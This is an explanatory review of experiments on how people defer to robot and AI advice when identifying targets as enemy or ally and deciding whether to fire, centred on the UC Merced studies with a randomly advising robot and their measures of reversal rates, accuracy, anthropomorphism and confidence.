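# Robot advice in military target identification: experiments on enemy-or-ally judgments and decisions to fire

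## How people and machines share the work of identifying targets

In a military operation, target identification means deciding whether a detected person, place or vehicle is an enemy, a friend or a civilian. Armed forces increasingly use software to help people make this judgment, and a small group of researchers has run experiments on how this help affects their decisions. Participants in these experiments look at an image, classify the target as enemy or ally, learn whether a robot or an algorithm agrees, and then keep or change their answer. In one set of experiments, at the University of California, Merced, participants also choose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

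The experiments are relevant to the common assurance that humans will decide whether to act on recommendations from artificial intelligence (AI) in war. How much safety this adds depends on whether the human notices when the machine is wrong.

### From detection to the use of force

A sensor or an observer first detects a possible target, such as a vehicle on a road, a figure on a roof or a return on a radar screen. The next step is to identify it. A commander or operator then decides whether to use force, and that decision depends on more than the target's identity. An operator who is sure that a truck belongs to the enemy may still have to hold fire because families live nearby.

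Software can help at each step by flagging an object that a tired analyst would miss, labelling it, or recommending a strike. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the term "decision-support system" for algorithms that suggest a solution which a human expert may accept or reject. It lists the US military's Maven Smart System, which helps staff to identify targets, among those already in use. In the experiments, the machine gives its advice at the identification step. Participants are always shown a target, so they don't have to find one.

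Machines differ in how much they may do on their own. Some only advise, and nothing happens until a person acts on the recommendation. Others select and attack targets themselves while a person watches and can stop them. A fully autonomous weapon does so with nobody in a position to intervene. Specialists describe the human in these three arrangements as "in", "on" and "out of" the loop. The experiments concern machines that advise. An operator who approves whatever the machine recommends has in practice handed the decision to it, even if the rules leave that decision to a person, and the experiments offer a way to measure how close people come to doing that.

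### Two ways to be wrong about firing

An operator deciding whether to fire can mistakenly strike a friend or a civilian, or mistakenly spare an enemy. The first mistake kills people who should have lived, and nobody can undo it. The harm from the second depends on what the enemy does next. An enemy who escapes may soon kill soldiers or civilians, or may turn up again later, when someone can reassess the target.

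Two people who agree about what they see can still reasonably disagree about whether to fire, because they may weigh the two possible mistakes differently. Let *p* be the probability that the target is an enemy, *S* the harm from striking wrongly and *W* the harm from wrongly holding fire. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *S* from firing and *p* × *W* from holding fire, so firing is the less harmful choice only when *p* is greater than *S* / (*S* + *W*). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the operator should fire whenever the target is more likely than not to be an enemy. If a wrongful strike is nine times as harmful, the operator needs to be more than 90% sure.

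People seem to weigh more than the consequences when they compare wrongly firing with wrongly holding fire. Kahn and her co-authors point to psychological research in which people consistently blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are equal. In the Merced experiments, reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) told participants that failing to kill enemies would also lead to civilian deaths, so that they would not see never firing as a way to keep the innocent safe. Most accuracy figures in this field nevertheless count both mistakes alike, so nobody can tell from an accuracy of 70% how many of the remaining 30% were civilians marked as enemies.

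The studies also differ in whom participants are supposed to spare. In the Merced experiments, an "ally" is a civilian. Kahn and her co-authors ran experiments on identifying aircraft with military cadets and compared the results with an earlier survey of the public. In those experiments, "friendly" means belonging to the participant's own armed forces. The corresponding real-world errors are killing civilians and shooting down one's own pilots. Participants in the aircraft experiments only identify the aircraft and never fire.

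### Answer, advice, second answer

In both the Merced experiments and the aircraft experiments, the participant gives a first answer, receives the adviser's recommendation, and answers again. Psychologists call this arrangement a judge-advisor system, with the human as judge. It is also the usual method outside military research. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them used this kind of sequence.

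The design is useful because participants give their own answer before seeing the machine's advice. If a participant saw the image and the machine's label together and answered "enemy", matching the label, researchers could not tell whether she had followed the machine or reached the same view unaided. When she has already answered and then changes her answer after contrary advice, the advice probably caused the change. The researchers also control the advice. If they choose at random when the adviser will disagree, the targets that it disagrees on are, on average, no harder than the rest, so the difference in how often people change their minds is due to the adviser.

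People sometimes change an answer simply because they are asked twice, so a change after the adviser disagrees is only probably due to the advice. Trials in which the adviser agrees show roughly how often this happens, but agreement also tends to make people more committed to their answers, so the comparison may somewhat overstate the adviser's influence. The aircraft experiments include a control condition with no advice, but it cannot serve as a baseline because participants in it had no chance to revise their answers.

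Real operators may see the machine's nomination before they form any opinion. Holbrook and his co-authors propose making people think first as one remedy for excessive deference, and both their design and the aircraft design already do this. The rates at which people gave way in these experiments may therefore understate how often they would do so if the machine's label came first, but the experiments did not test this.

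A reversal is a change of answer after advice, and a reversal rate means little without its denominator. If a participant completes ten advised trials, meets disagreement in five and reverses in three of those, the rate is 60% of disagreements but 30% of all advised trials. The rate among disagreements is the better measure of influence, because a participant cannot give way to an adviser who already agrees. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) likewise define a person's level of reliance as the probability that she chooses the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from her own.

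### Trust, reliance and overtrust

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour. The standard definition of trust comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people use automatic systems. They say a person trusts another person or a machine when she expects it to help her reach her goals in a situation where she is uncertain and has something to lose. In their model, beliefs lead to attitudes such as trust, then to intentions, and then to behaviour, but other factors can intervene at every step. An operator may trust a system but have no time to consult it. Another, as Raees and Papangelis note, may think poorly of a system but have to rely on it anyway. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a weak guide to what people will do when the machine contradicts them, and the reversal rate is only weak evidence of how they feel about it.

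Lee and See use the term "calibration" for the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's real capabilities. They call trust that exceeds those capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Wagner and Nayyar, in *A theoretical conceptualization for overtrust* (2018), restated the idea in terms of risk, saying that a person overtrusts when her trust does not match the true risk of the situation. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, apply this to a robot's recommendations. A person overtrusts the robot if she underestimates the chance that its recommendation is faulty, the harm that following it could do, or both. A participant who knows that an adviser errs one time in ten can still overtrust it if she has not grasped that an error could mean firing on a family in a house.

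On this definition, overtrust is a mistaken estimate in someone's head. Experimenters cannot see that estimate, only whether someone follows a recommendation. In their work on emergencies, Holbrook and his co-authors say they measure overtrust by whether participants follow the robot. This is sensible, but it is an inference, because people follow bad advice for other reasons, such as politeness, boredom, or a guess about what the experimenter wants.

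### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automation. Research on it began in aviation and spread to medicine. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed this research with a focus on health care and found that decision aids mostly improve performance but also introduce new errors that often go unrecognized. These are either errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, or errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong warning or instruction.

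*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment on prescribing drugs, found both kinds of error. Correct computer alerts cut participants' prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to flag a dangerous prescription, participants missed 28.7% more errors than a comparison group that had no software. A military operator would make the same kind of error by overlooking a civilian in the target area because the system did not mark one. The aircraft experiments capture errors of commission but, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, cannot detect these omissions, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving a recommendation.

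The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice from an algorithm that they should follow. Lee and See mention paper mill operators who refused to use automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Aversion can also lead to deaths. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew overrode it.

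In a task with only two possible answers, an adviser who disagrees with the participant must be right where she is wrong, or wrong where she is right. Crossing this with her response gives four outcomes, under the names that Kahn and her co-authors use:

| | She follows the advice and changes her answer | She rejects the advice and keeps her answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice correct** (her first answer was wrong) | Correct use: the adviser repairs her mistake | Algorithm aversion: her mistake stands |
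| **Advice incorrect** (her first answer was right) | Automation bias: she gives up a right answer | Correct rejection: she catches the adviser's mistake |

The table applies only where the adviser and participant disagree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts outcomes the same way under different labels and warns that nobody can infer reliance from cases where the adviser and participant already agree.

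A person who follows incorrect advice may kill a civilian, if the adviser's label was "enemy", or let an enemy go, if it was "ally". Rejecting correct advice can also lead to either error. Training operators to doubt the machine would therefore prevent some errors of each kind and cause others, and whether it helped overall would depend on how accurate the machine was.

### How much reliance is the right amount

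The names in the table sound like diagnoses, but the cells record only how things turned out. Suppose that a participant's first answers are right 70% of the time and the adviser's are right 90% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Write *h* for her accuracy and *a* for the adviser's. When the two disagree, the probability that the adviser is the one who is right is

*a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)],

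which here is 0.27 / 0.34, or about 79%. If she has nothing else to go on, she should give way every time. In about one disagreement in five she will then abandon a right answer, and a researcher who uses the table will count each of these as automation bias, although she could not have chosen better.

A person's reliance on advice is calibrated when they follow it as often as they should, given its accuracy and their own. Guo and colleagues make this precise by comparing people with a perfectly rational decision-maker who has the same information and payoffs. Someone who follows the AI more often than this decision-maker over-relies on it, and someone who follows it less often under-relies. They then separate two sources of loss. One is following the AI too often or too seldom overall. The other, which they call discrimination loss, is following it about the right number of times but on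 the wrong occasions, by deferring to it on targets the person saw clearly and overruling it on targets the person hardly saw.

Discrimination, the ability to tell good advice from bad, matters most for the idea of the human as a safeguard. Always following the machine or always ignoring it gives the same result as using the machine or the person alone. To do better than both, the person must be able to tell, at least some of the time, who is right when they disagree, and that requires an independent way to check the advice. Kahn and her co-authors therefore counted automation bias and algorithm aversion only in the easier rounds of their task, where participants could check the advice by comparing the aircraft with a guide. Even in those rounds, they note, a participant who kept a wrong answer may have been confident in her own judgment rather than distrustful of algorithms.

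### The evidence on targeting

No single study covers the whole path from a machine's recommendation to a soldier's decision. The Merced experiments show how often people drop an identification, and change their minds about firing, when a robot with no information about the target contradicts them. The survey experiments on aircraft can show whether future officers respond to advice differently from the public, and whether it matters if the adviser is an algorithm or a human analyst. Laboratory studies of imperfect identification aids vary both the aid's reliability and what people know about it, so they can show whether people rely more on more accurate aids and whether anything makes them check the advice. A field study that gave cadets a robot adviser for three months can show whether reactions seen in a single session last once the machine is familiar. The record of real weapons and targeting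 systems is the only evidence that includes real deaths. It is also the hardest to use for establishing cause and effect, because nobody ran the same engagement with and without the machine's advice.

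## The UC Merced experiments with a robot that advised at random

Colin Holbrook, a cognitive scientist at UC Merced, spent the first part of his career studying culture and human decision-making. He turned to robots after attending research briefings funded by the US Air Force, according to UC Merced's *How I AI*, a profile of his laboratory. He said that plans for swarms of autonomous drones with a human operator "in the loop" were "frightening" to anyone who knew anything about psychology.

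Colin Holbrook, Daniel Holman, Joshua Clingo and Alan Wagner published two experiments in *Scientific Reports* in September 2024. The robot in both had no information about the targets, so following its advice would not, on average, make participants more accurate.

### One trial, step by step

The participant controls the missile of a simulated drone that flies itself to twelve destinations, one per trial. Violent enemies occupy some destinations, and civilian allies occupy the others. At each destination, the participant sees eight greyscale aerial photographs of buildings for 650 milliseconds each, with no pause between them, or 5.2 seconds in total. Each photograph carries a symbol, a checkmark for "enemy" or a tilde for "ally". Each series always contains four of each symbol, in varying order.

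One of the eight photographs, always one of those shown third to sixth, then reappears without its symbol, and the participant must say which symbol it had. She can look at the photograph for as long as she likes, but this helps little because nothing about the buildings shows who is inside. She has to remember a symbol that she saw for two-thirds of a second. If she guesses, she has a 50% chance of being right.

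She answers "enemy" or "ally" and rates her confidence from 0 to 100. The robot then gives its opinion, for example "I don't agree—I think that this image contained an enemy checkmark". She answers and rates her confidence again. The robot comments on the second answer, thanking her if she has changed her mind and repeating its objection if she has not. She then fires the missile or withdraws. If she fires, an animation shows the site exploding. The next trial begins without feedback on whether the target was an enemy.

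The robot agreed with the participant's first answer in six trials and disagreed in the other six, in an order fixed in advance, regardless of what that answer was. Its advice was random in the sense that the photographs appeared in random order, so chance alone determined whether a particular disagreement was correct.

Holbrook and colleagues gave participants no feedback on accuracy because they wanted to model decisions that people must make before they know the truth. Psychologists distinguish risk, where a person knows the odds, from ambiguity, where the person lacks the information to work them out. Participants faced ambiguity, since they knew neither how good the robot was nor how well they were doing. Operators of real drones may also never learn whether their decisions were correct. The researchers mention military strikes after which officials presume that the dead were combatants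 unless someone proves otherwise.

They also ran pilot tests to make the task hard enough that participants would be unsure of their answers and might defer to the robot, but not so hard that they would have no reason to resist it. In UC Merced's press release, *Study* (2024), Holbrook described the resulting task as "doable but hard".

The reversal rates depend on this choice. The Australian Army Research Centre describes 2024 experiments in which researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra asked people whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without help from an AI vision system. In fairly simple scenes, where participants felt sure of what they saw, the system had no significant influence on their choices. The Merced results therefore apply to people who are unsure, and are weak evidence of how often people defer to machines in general.

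### The briefing and the participants

Before the trials, participants watched a slideshow that explained the task and was meant to make them care about it. It showed civilians, some of them children, a drone firing a missile, and the devastation after a strike. The researchers urged participants to treat the simulation as seriously as they could. They also warned that surviving enemies would kill civilians, so sparing every target would not keep civilians safe.

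The robot introduced itself as a partner that would make an independent assessment. It said that it was programmed to process images of this kind, that it could make mistakes, and that the final decisions belonged to the participant. It also claimed that its software was separate from the software showing the photographs, which presumably made participants less likely to suspect that it already had the answers. The robot could not actually process the photographs, though in the laboratory version it turned towards them as though watching.

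Participants therefore had a reason to listen to the robot and an explicit warning that it might be wrong, but nobody told them that its advice was random. In their one practice trial, the robot always agreed with them.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 135 undergraduates, who received course credit. Their average age was 21, and 78.5% were women. They worked with a life-size humanoid robot or a projection of one. Holbrook and colleagues had preregistered a target of 100 participants, but a delay in preparing another study gave them time to test 145, and they dropped ten sessions in which equipment failed. Testing more people than planned can produce false findings if researchers stop when the results look good, but the main effect here was so large that this is not a serious worry.

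For the second experiment, the researchers recruited adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The 423 people in the final sample received $4.50 each. They were older, with an average age of 42, and 42.8% were women. Each met one of three animated robots on a computer screen, ranging from the same humanoid to a box-like machine that gave its advice as text.

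The evidence that participants took the task seriously comes mostly from their own reports. Students said in later interviews and questionnaires that they had, and the researchers excluded online participants who did not report the same. People may say this out of politeness. Participants' first answers are better evidence, because well over half were correct on a task that demanded close attention.

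### How often participants gave way

When the robot agreed with them, participants almost never changed their answers. When it disagreed, they changed them more often than not.

| | Experiment 1 (135 students) | Experiment 2 (423 adults online) |
|---|---|---|
| Identification kept after the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Identification reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decision about force went against the first identification, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
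| First identifications correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final identifications correct, trials with disagreement | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Final identifications correct, all trials (arithmetic) | about 63% | about 53% |

A second chance to answer cannot explain much of this, because participants also had one when the robot agreed with them, and they then changed only 1.2% and 2.2% of their answers. Politeness towards someone in the room doesn't seem to be the reason either, because online participants met neither a robot nor a researcher in person and deferred to the robot at least as often as the students did.

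The online participants may have deferred to the robot more often because the task was harder for them. Their first answers were less accurate, and they viewed the photographs on their own computers, whereas the students saw them projected large on a wall. But the two groups also differed in age, sex and setting. Participants were not randomly assigned to the laboratory or the internet, so the experiments cannot show which difference mattered.

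Participants changed their minds in about two-thirds of the cases where the robot disagreed with them. This is the best-known figure from the research, and press accounts have often misreported it as a share of people. UC Merced announced that about two-thirds of people had let a robot change their minds, and The Engineer's *Study shows alarming level of trust in AI* reported that "two-thirds of subjects" had let the AI influence their decisions. Further down, the university's release correctly says that participants changed their minds about two-thirds of the time.

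The robot disagreed with each participant six times, and participants gave way about 3.5 times on average in the laboratory and about four times online. These results do not show that one person in three is immune to the robot. An average of four could mean that two-thirds of participants always gave way and the rest never did, or that everyone gave way four times in six. If all participants had been equally likely to give way each time, fewer than one in a hundred would have kept every answer. People surely differ in how readily they give way, so more of them probably kept every answer, but the averages do not show how many.

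Which pattern is closer to the truth matters to an armed force choosing operators. If some people reliably resist bad advice, it could select them, but selection would achieve much less if nearly everyone gives way some of the time.

The figure also covers only the trials in which the robot disagreed with the participant. Across all twelve trials, participants changed about 30% of their answers in the first experiment and 35% in the second.

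### What the advice did to accuracy

Random advice about two possible answers is right half the time overall, but much less often when it contradicts someone who usually answers correctly. The students' first answers were right in 72.1% of trials, so the robot was right about 72% of the time when it agreed with them and about 28% of the time when it disagreed. The formula in the previous section gives the same result, because it reduces to 1 − *h*, the participant's error rate, when the adviser's accuracy is one half. A participant who knew the advice was random would have had no reason to change an answer.

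For every 100 disagreements in the first experiment, students began with about 72 right answers and ended with about 54, a net loss of 18.3. They changed 58.3 answers in all, so they must have abandoned 38.3 right answers and corrected 20.0 wrong ones. They therefore gave up 53% of the right answers that the robot contradicted and corrected 72% of the wrong ones. This assumes that first answers were about as accurate in trials with disagreement as in the others, which is likely, since the photographs came in random order.

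The students did not follow the robot blindly. They kept right answers more often than wrong ones, presumably because they had sometimes seen the symbol clearly. If they had changed right and wrong answers at the same rate, their accuracy would have dropped to about 46%, so their own judgment saved seven or eight percentage points. Even so, listening to the robot lowered their accuracy by 18 points.

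In the second experiment, online participants changed 67.3% of the answers that the robot contradicted, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. By the same calculation, they gave up about 70% of their right answers and corrected only about 62% of their wrong ones. Holbrook and colleagues report the opposite, that participants in both experiments were less likely to reverse a right answer than a wrong one, and their statistical model supports this.

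These results cannot all be correct if first answers were equally accurate in both kinds of trial. People who changed 67.3% of their answers regardless of whether they were right would have ended with about 45% accuracy, and people who changed wrong answers more readily would have ended higher. The published figure of 41.3% is lower than either. It would fit only if first answers had been right more than 75% of the time in trials with disagreement, against 65% overall, which is very unlikely with so many trials. Probably one of the percentages contains an error or comes from a different set of trials. If the model is right, accuracy after disagreement was closer to 50%. The data are public, so someone could check. The claim that bad advice made online participants less accurate than a coin toss depends on how this discrepancy is resolved, but the reversal rate of 67.3% does not.

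Press accounts can also mislead readers about accuracy. UC Merced stated that participants' first choices were right about 70% of the time and that their final choices fell to about 50%, which a reader would take to cover all final choices. The large losses occurred only when the robot disagreed, which was half the time. When it agreed, people kept their answers and accuracy hardly changed.

Across all trials, final accuracy was roughly 63% in the first experiment and 53% in the second. These figures are calculated from the published rates, again assuming that first answers were equally accurate in both kinds of trial. Overall, accuracy fell by about nine percentage points for the students and twelve for the online participants, though the second figure depends on the doubtful 41.3%. The university's "about 50%" is close to the overall final accuracy for the online group, but for the students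 it makes the loss look more than twice as large as it was.

Both measures are valid. The loss after disagreement measures how much harm an adviser does when it contradicts someone without good reason. The overall loss also depends on how often the adviser does this, which the researchers set at half the time. A real system that seldom contradicted its operators would have fewer chances to mislead them, even if they deferred to it just as readily.

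### From identification to the missile

In each trial of the published procedure, participants first identified the symbol as enemy or ally, then decided whether to fire or withdraw only once, after all the advice. The university's press release reads as though they had also made that decision before the robot spoke. When Holbrook and colleagues write that people reversed their decisions to kill, they mean that people acted against their first identification, by firing on a target they had first called an ally or withdrawing from one they had first called an enemy.

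The researchers treat the decision to fire as a separate measure for two reasons. Killing people is graver than labelling a picture, so someone may say "enemy" and still hesitate to fire. The robot also spoke again just before this decision. A participant who had insisted on "enemy" might hear "I still think these are allies", so the decision to fire came after two rounds of pressure, while the second identification came after one.

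The rates for force were close to those for identification, which suggests that most people who accepted the robot's label also acted on it. In the first experiment, 61.9% of decisions about force went against the first identification, while 58.3% of identifications changed. So in at least 3.6% of disagreements, a student kept her first identification but acted against it.

In such a case, the robot's second objection may have persuaded the participant, or she may still have believed the target was an enemy but not been sure enough to kill. If she is only 60% sure and thinks a wrongful strike is much worse than a missed enemy, she can sensibly answer "enemy" and then withdraw. The measure counts this caution as a reversal in the robot's favour. Conversely, if a participant changes her answer from "ally" to "enemy" and then cannot bring herself to fire, the measure counts her as not following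 the robot, even though it changed her belief.

The measure of force is thus closer to the decision that matters in war, but it reflects both what people believed about the target and how willing they were to kill. The identification rate measures the robot's influence on belief more cleanly. All the published accuracy figures are also for identification, so they do not show how many simulated civilians died because of the robot's advice.

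### Whether people resist advice to kill

In both experiments, participants gave up the answer "enemy" more readily than "ally". The robot was in effect recommending mercy when it disagreed with "enemy" and a strike when it disagreed with "ally". Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people took the simulation seriously and were reluctant even to pretend to kill. They also suggest that people outside the laboratory might be less susceptible to unreliable AI advice to do harm than to unreliable advice to refrain from it.

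The difference is statistically reliable. In Holbrook and colleagues' models, a first answer of "enemy" raised the chance of a reversal, with a coefficient of 0.49 in the first experiment and 0.45 in the second. For decisions about force, the coefficients were 0.75 and 0.85. If these are on a log-odds scale, as is usual in models of yes-or-no outcomes, a first answer of "enemy" multiplied the odds of changing the identification by about 1.6 and the odds of acting against it by 2.1 to 2.3.

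If half of the answers that the robot contradicted were "enemy", the students reversed roughly 64% of those and 52% of their "ally" answers. The online participants reversed roughly 72% and 62%. These are estimates from the coefficients, and the true gaps could be somewhat smaller or larger. People may well be less susceptible to advice to harm, but the estimates suggest that participants in this task were still highly susceptible to it, agreeing at least half the time when the robot urged them to treat a supposed civilian as an enemy.

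The models are also a weaker test of the inference than they appear, because they estimate a single effect of the first answer across trials in which the robot agreed and trials in which it disagreed. This makes little difference for identifications, since people hardly ever changed an answer after the robot agreed. It may matter for decisions to use force. Suppose a participant answers "enemy", hears the robot agree, answers "enemy" again, and then withdraws. She has acted against her first identification and so adds to the apparent asymmetry, although the robot never advised her to spare anyone. The researchers anticipated such cases and had the robot reply, "Wait—you're disengaging when we both agree they are enemies?" Part of the larger effect on force could therefore be a reluctance to fire that would exist without any robot.

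The word "unreliable" is also a problem, because resisting bad advice to kill means rejecting the label "enemy" when it is false. The models include the participant's first answer and whether it was right, but not the interaction between them, so they cannot show whether people were any better at catching false "enemy" labels than at accepting true ones. A participant who keeps the answer "ally" regardless of the truth rejects good advice to kill as well as bad, and in the briefing's scenario the enemies she spares go on to kill civilians.

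The design also allows explanations other than reluctance to kill. A checkmark always meant "enemy" and a tilde always meant "ally", so participants may have held on to one answer more firmly because they remembered its symbol better. Swapping the symbols for half of the participants would have tested this. Reluctance to kill is still the more natural explanation, partly because the asymmetry was larger for decisions about force, which depended less on the symbols and more on the prospect of firing a missile.

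If reluctance explains the asymmetry, then the asymmetry depends on how people weigh the two possible mistakes. Participants had just looked at pictures of civilians and the aftermath of a drone strike, and no enemy could hurt them. A soldier who expects an attack from the building in front of her may fear sparing an enemy more than killing a civilian. She might then accept the label "enemy" more quickly than "ally", which would reverse the asymmetry. The Merced experiments did not vary the danger to participants, so they provide no evidence on this.

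In a later study, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), military cadets played drone operators who had to weigh the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. They decided whether to attack without AI support, with an "aggressive" AI and with a "conservative" one that favoured restraint. The AI's input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult situations, but the study does not settle whether people resist one kind of advice more than the other. The cadets also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI.

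## Whether the robot's body, manner and apparent intelligence mattered

Holbrook and colleagues expected participants to defer more to a robot that was physically present, and to one that looked and behaved like a person. Military targeting systems usually present their advice to an operator as a label on a screen, so the experiments would reveal little about these systems if participants had deferred only to a humanoid robot standing beside them.

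### A robot in the room and a robot on the wall

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 66 students to a physical robot and 69 to a projection of it. The robot was a RoboThespian, a humanoid 1.75 metres tall with a moving torso, arms and fingers and a face projected from inside its head. It stood two metres from the participant's table. The projection was the same height, appeared at about the same distance, and spoke and moved in the same way. Both versions could hold a very simple conversation, in which they asked whether the participant understood the task and software recognized a "yes" or "no" in reply.

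Earlier research gave some reason to expect that a robot would influence people more in person than on a screen. In one experiment that Holbrook and colleagues cite, people complied more often with a robot's odd suggestions, such as throwing books into the trash, when it was in the room than when it appeared on a screen. Other researchers had not always found such effects. In the drone task, the robot's disagreement changed identifications and decisions about force to much the same extent whether the robot was physically present or projected.

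Physical presence may still matter, because the estimated difference for identifications was close to zero but very uncertain. If the model uses a log-odds scale, the 95% confidence interval means that disagreement could have had anywhere from about a quarter to more than three times as much effect on the odds of a reversal when the robot was physically present as when it wasn't. The review *Enhancing trust in healthcare robotics* describes a small medical study with a result similar to the Merced one. The 17 doctors and nurses in that study made similar numbers of errors with advice from a robot and from a computer, and gave both similar trust ratings. With so few people, the study could have detected only a large difference.

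### Human shape and speech

The second experiment compared three animated robots on a computer screen. One was the humanoid from the first experiment, with its gestures and facial expressions. Another was a motionless machine with cameras. It spoke the same lines in the same voice. The third looked like that machine and explained the task aloud, but during the trials it was silent and showed only a text box with the word for "enemy" or "ally".

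Afterwards, participants rated their robot on the Godspeed questionnaire, a standard set of scales for social robots. Each item is a scale from 1 to 5 between two opposites, such as "incompetent" and "competent" or "artificial" and "lifelike". The items form five scores, for intelligence, anthropomorphism, animacy (how alive the robot seems), likeability and safety.

| | Talking humanoid (146 people) | Talking machine (139) | Machine with text box (138) |
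|---|---|---|---|
| Identifications reversed after disagreement | 67.9% | 68.9% | 65.1% |
| Anthropomorphism rating (out of 5) | 2.61 | 2.54 | 2.30 |
| Intelligence rating (out of 5) | 4.00 | 4.17 | 3.97 |

The gap between the humanoid and the text box is about three percentage points, or one extra reversal for every six participants, since the robot disagreed with each participant six times. This gap may be due to chance. With some 850 disagreements per robot, a gap this large would appear about one time in five if the two were equally persuasive, and more often if some people are generally easier to persuade than others.

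Holbrook and colleagues report a statistically significant effect of anthropomorphism on identifications, which they call small. However, their test compares the robots on how much difference it made when a robot disagreed rather than agreed with the participant. The published coefficients are also negative, which under the coding they describe would mean that disagreement made less difference with the talking robots. The percentages are therefore more reliable, and they show that the three robots had nearly the same influence.

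The humanoid did no better than the talking machine, so a human shape added nothing measurable to the effect of speech, if speech had one. Unlike the text-box machine, both talking robots also reacted to participants' choices and repeated their objections when participants did not change their minds, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the voice from the effect of what the robots said.

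For military software, the most informative figure in the table is therefore 65.1%, the rate at which people gave way to a machine that had no face, did not argue and did not thank them for changing their minds. In UC Merced's profile of his laboratory, Holbrook recommends that designers avoid making robots too humanlike in some settings. If the drone results are a guide, replacing the humanoid with a text box would have prevented about one reversal in 25. Holbrook and colleagues argue that even a small effect matters across many lethal decisions. That is true if the effect is real, but most of the reversals would still have happened.

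The ratings suggest that the experiment tested anthropomorphism only weakly. Participants scored the humanoid only 0.31 points higher than the text-box machine for human likeness, and placed both below the middle of the scale. A larger difference in human likeness might have more effect. In experiments for a 2021 doctoral dissertation at UC Merced, *The Impact of Anthropomorphism on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Krishnamurthy found that anthropomorphism affected trust significantly at extreme levels. Holbrook and colleagues suggest instead that people consider whether a machine suits the task. A box with cameras looks well suited to classifying photographs, whereas a face and gestures might count for more in a negotiation or in judging someone's intentions.

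### Belief in the robot's competence

Participants' opinions of their robot mattered more than which robot they had. In both experiments, people who rated their robot as more intelligent were more likely to reverse their identifications and act against them when it disagreed. The published coefficients imply that a rating about two-thirds of a point above average went with a reversal rate of roughly 71% rather than 58% in the first experiment, and 79% rather than 67% in the second. These rough estimates rely on the researchers' description of the direction of the relationship, because the paper prints both coefficients with a minus sign.

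In the second experiment, participants also rated the robot's skill at the task and their own, from 1 ("terrible") to 5 ("perfect"). On average, they gave the robot 3.78 and themselves 2.85, even though their own first answers were more accurate than the robot's random advice. These ratings come closer to measuring overtrust than any reversal rate can. Participants who rated the robot further above themselves also deferred to it more often.

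Holbrook and colleagues use these results to argue that participants trusted the robot's competence and were not merely conforming. If participants had reversed only to avoid an argument or because the robot seemed to be in charge, their ratings of its intelligence should not have predicted who reversed, since neither motive requires believing that the robot is good at the task. The researchers claim only that belief in the robot's competence was part of the explanation. The text-box results support them, because people gave way almost as often to a machine that applied very little social pressure.

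The ratings of the robot are hard to interpret because participants gave them after the task. By then a typical participant had changed her answer at the robot's request three or four times. She might have concluded that it must be intelligent, because otherwise her own behaviour would look foolish. The ratings would then be a result of the reversals. She never learned which answers were right, so nothing in the task would have corrected her.

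A third factor could also explain both the ratings and the reversals. A participant who felt unsure might have rated the robot highly because it sounded confident, and deferred to it because she was guessing. Some people may both give higher ratings and defer more readily. The five Godspeed scores were correlated, so the intelligence score may partly reflect a generally favourable impression of the robot. Participants are less likely to have rated the robot highly out of politeness, at least in the laboratory, where an assistant moved them out of its sight before they completed the questionnaire.

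The first experiment gives another reason to doubt that higher intelligence ratings caused more reversals. Students rated the physical robot as slightly more intelligent than the projection, 4.09 against 3.86, but there was no sign that they followed it more. However, the difference in ratings was so small that the experiment could easily have missed a small effect on reversals. To establish cause, researchers would have to change people's beliefs about the robot's ability before the task, for instance by telling randomly chosen participants different things about its accuracy.

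### What agreement and disagreement did to confidence

Participants' average confidence ratings, on the scale from 0 to 100, were similar in both experiments.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial confidence, all trials | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| Change after the robot agreed and they kept their answer | about +16 | +16.1 |
| Initial confidence of those who held out against disagreement | 66.0 | 67.0 |
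| Change when they held out | −9.5 | −8.4 |
| Initial confidence of those who gave way | 48.9 | 50.0 |
| Final confidence of those who gave way | 48.4 | 54.0 |

People deferred to the robot mostly when they were already unsure, and they tended to be less sure of wrong answers, which helps to explain why the students kept right answers more often. But confidence varied widely within each group, and many people gave up answers they had felt fairly sure of.

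Participants who switched to the robot's answer did not become much more confident. A student persuaded that she had misremembered the symbol should have felt more confident in her new answer than in her old one, but the average confidence of students who switched stayed the same. Among online participants who switched, it rose by four points, which Holbrook and colleagues take as a sign that they trusted the robot's ability. The students' unchanged confidence is harder to reconcile with strong trust. They may have gone along with the robot without believing it, or they may have regarded both answers as guesses and felt they had nothing to lose by following it.

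The humanoid and the text box also affected confidence differently. Participants who kept their answer when the humanoid disagreed lost 10.6 points of confidence, compared with 7.1 for the text box. Those who changed their answer gained 2.6 points with the humanoid and 6.8 with the text box. Holbrook and colleagues had predicted the larger loss with the humanoid but not the smaller gain. One possible explanation is that the humanoid made disagreement uncomfortable without making its advice more convincing, while participants treated the text box more like an instrument reading.

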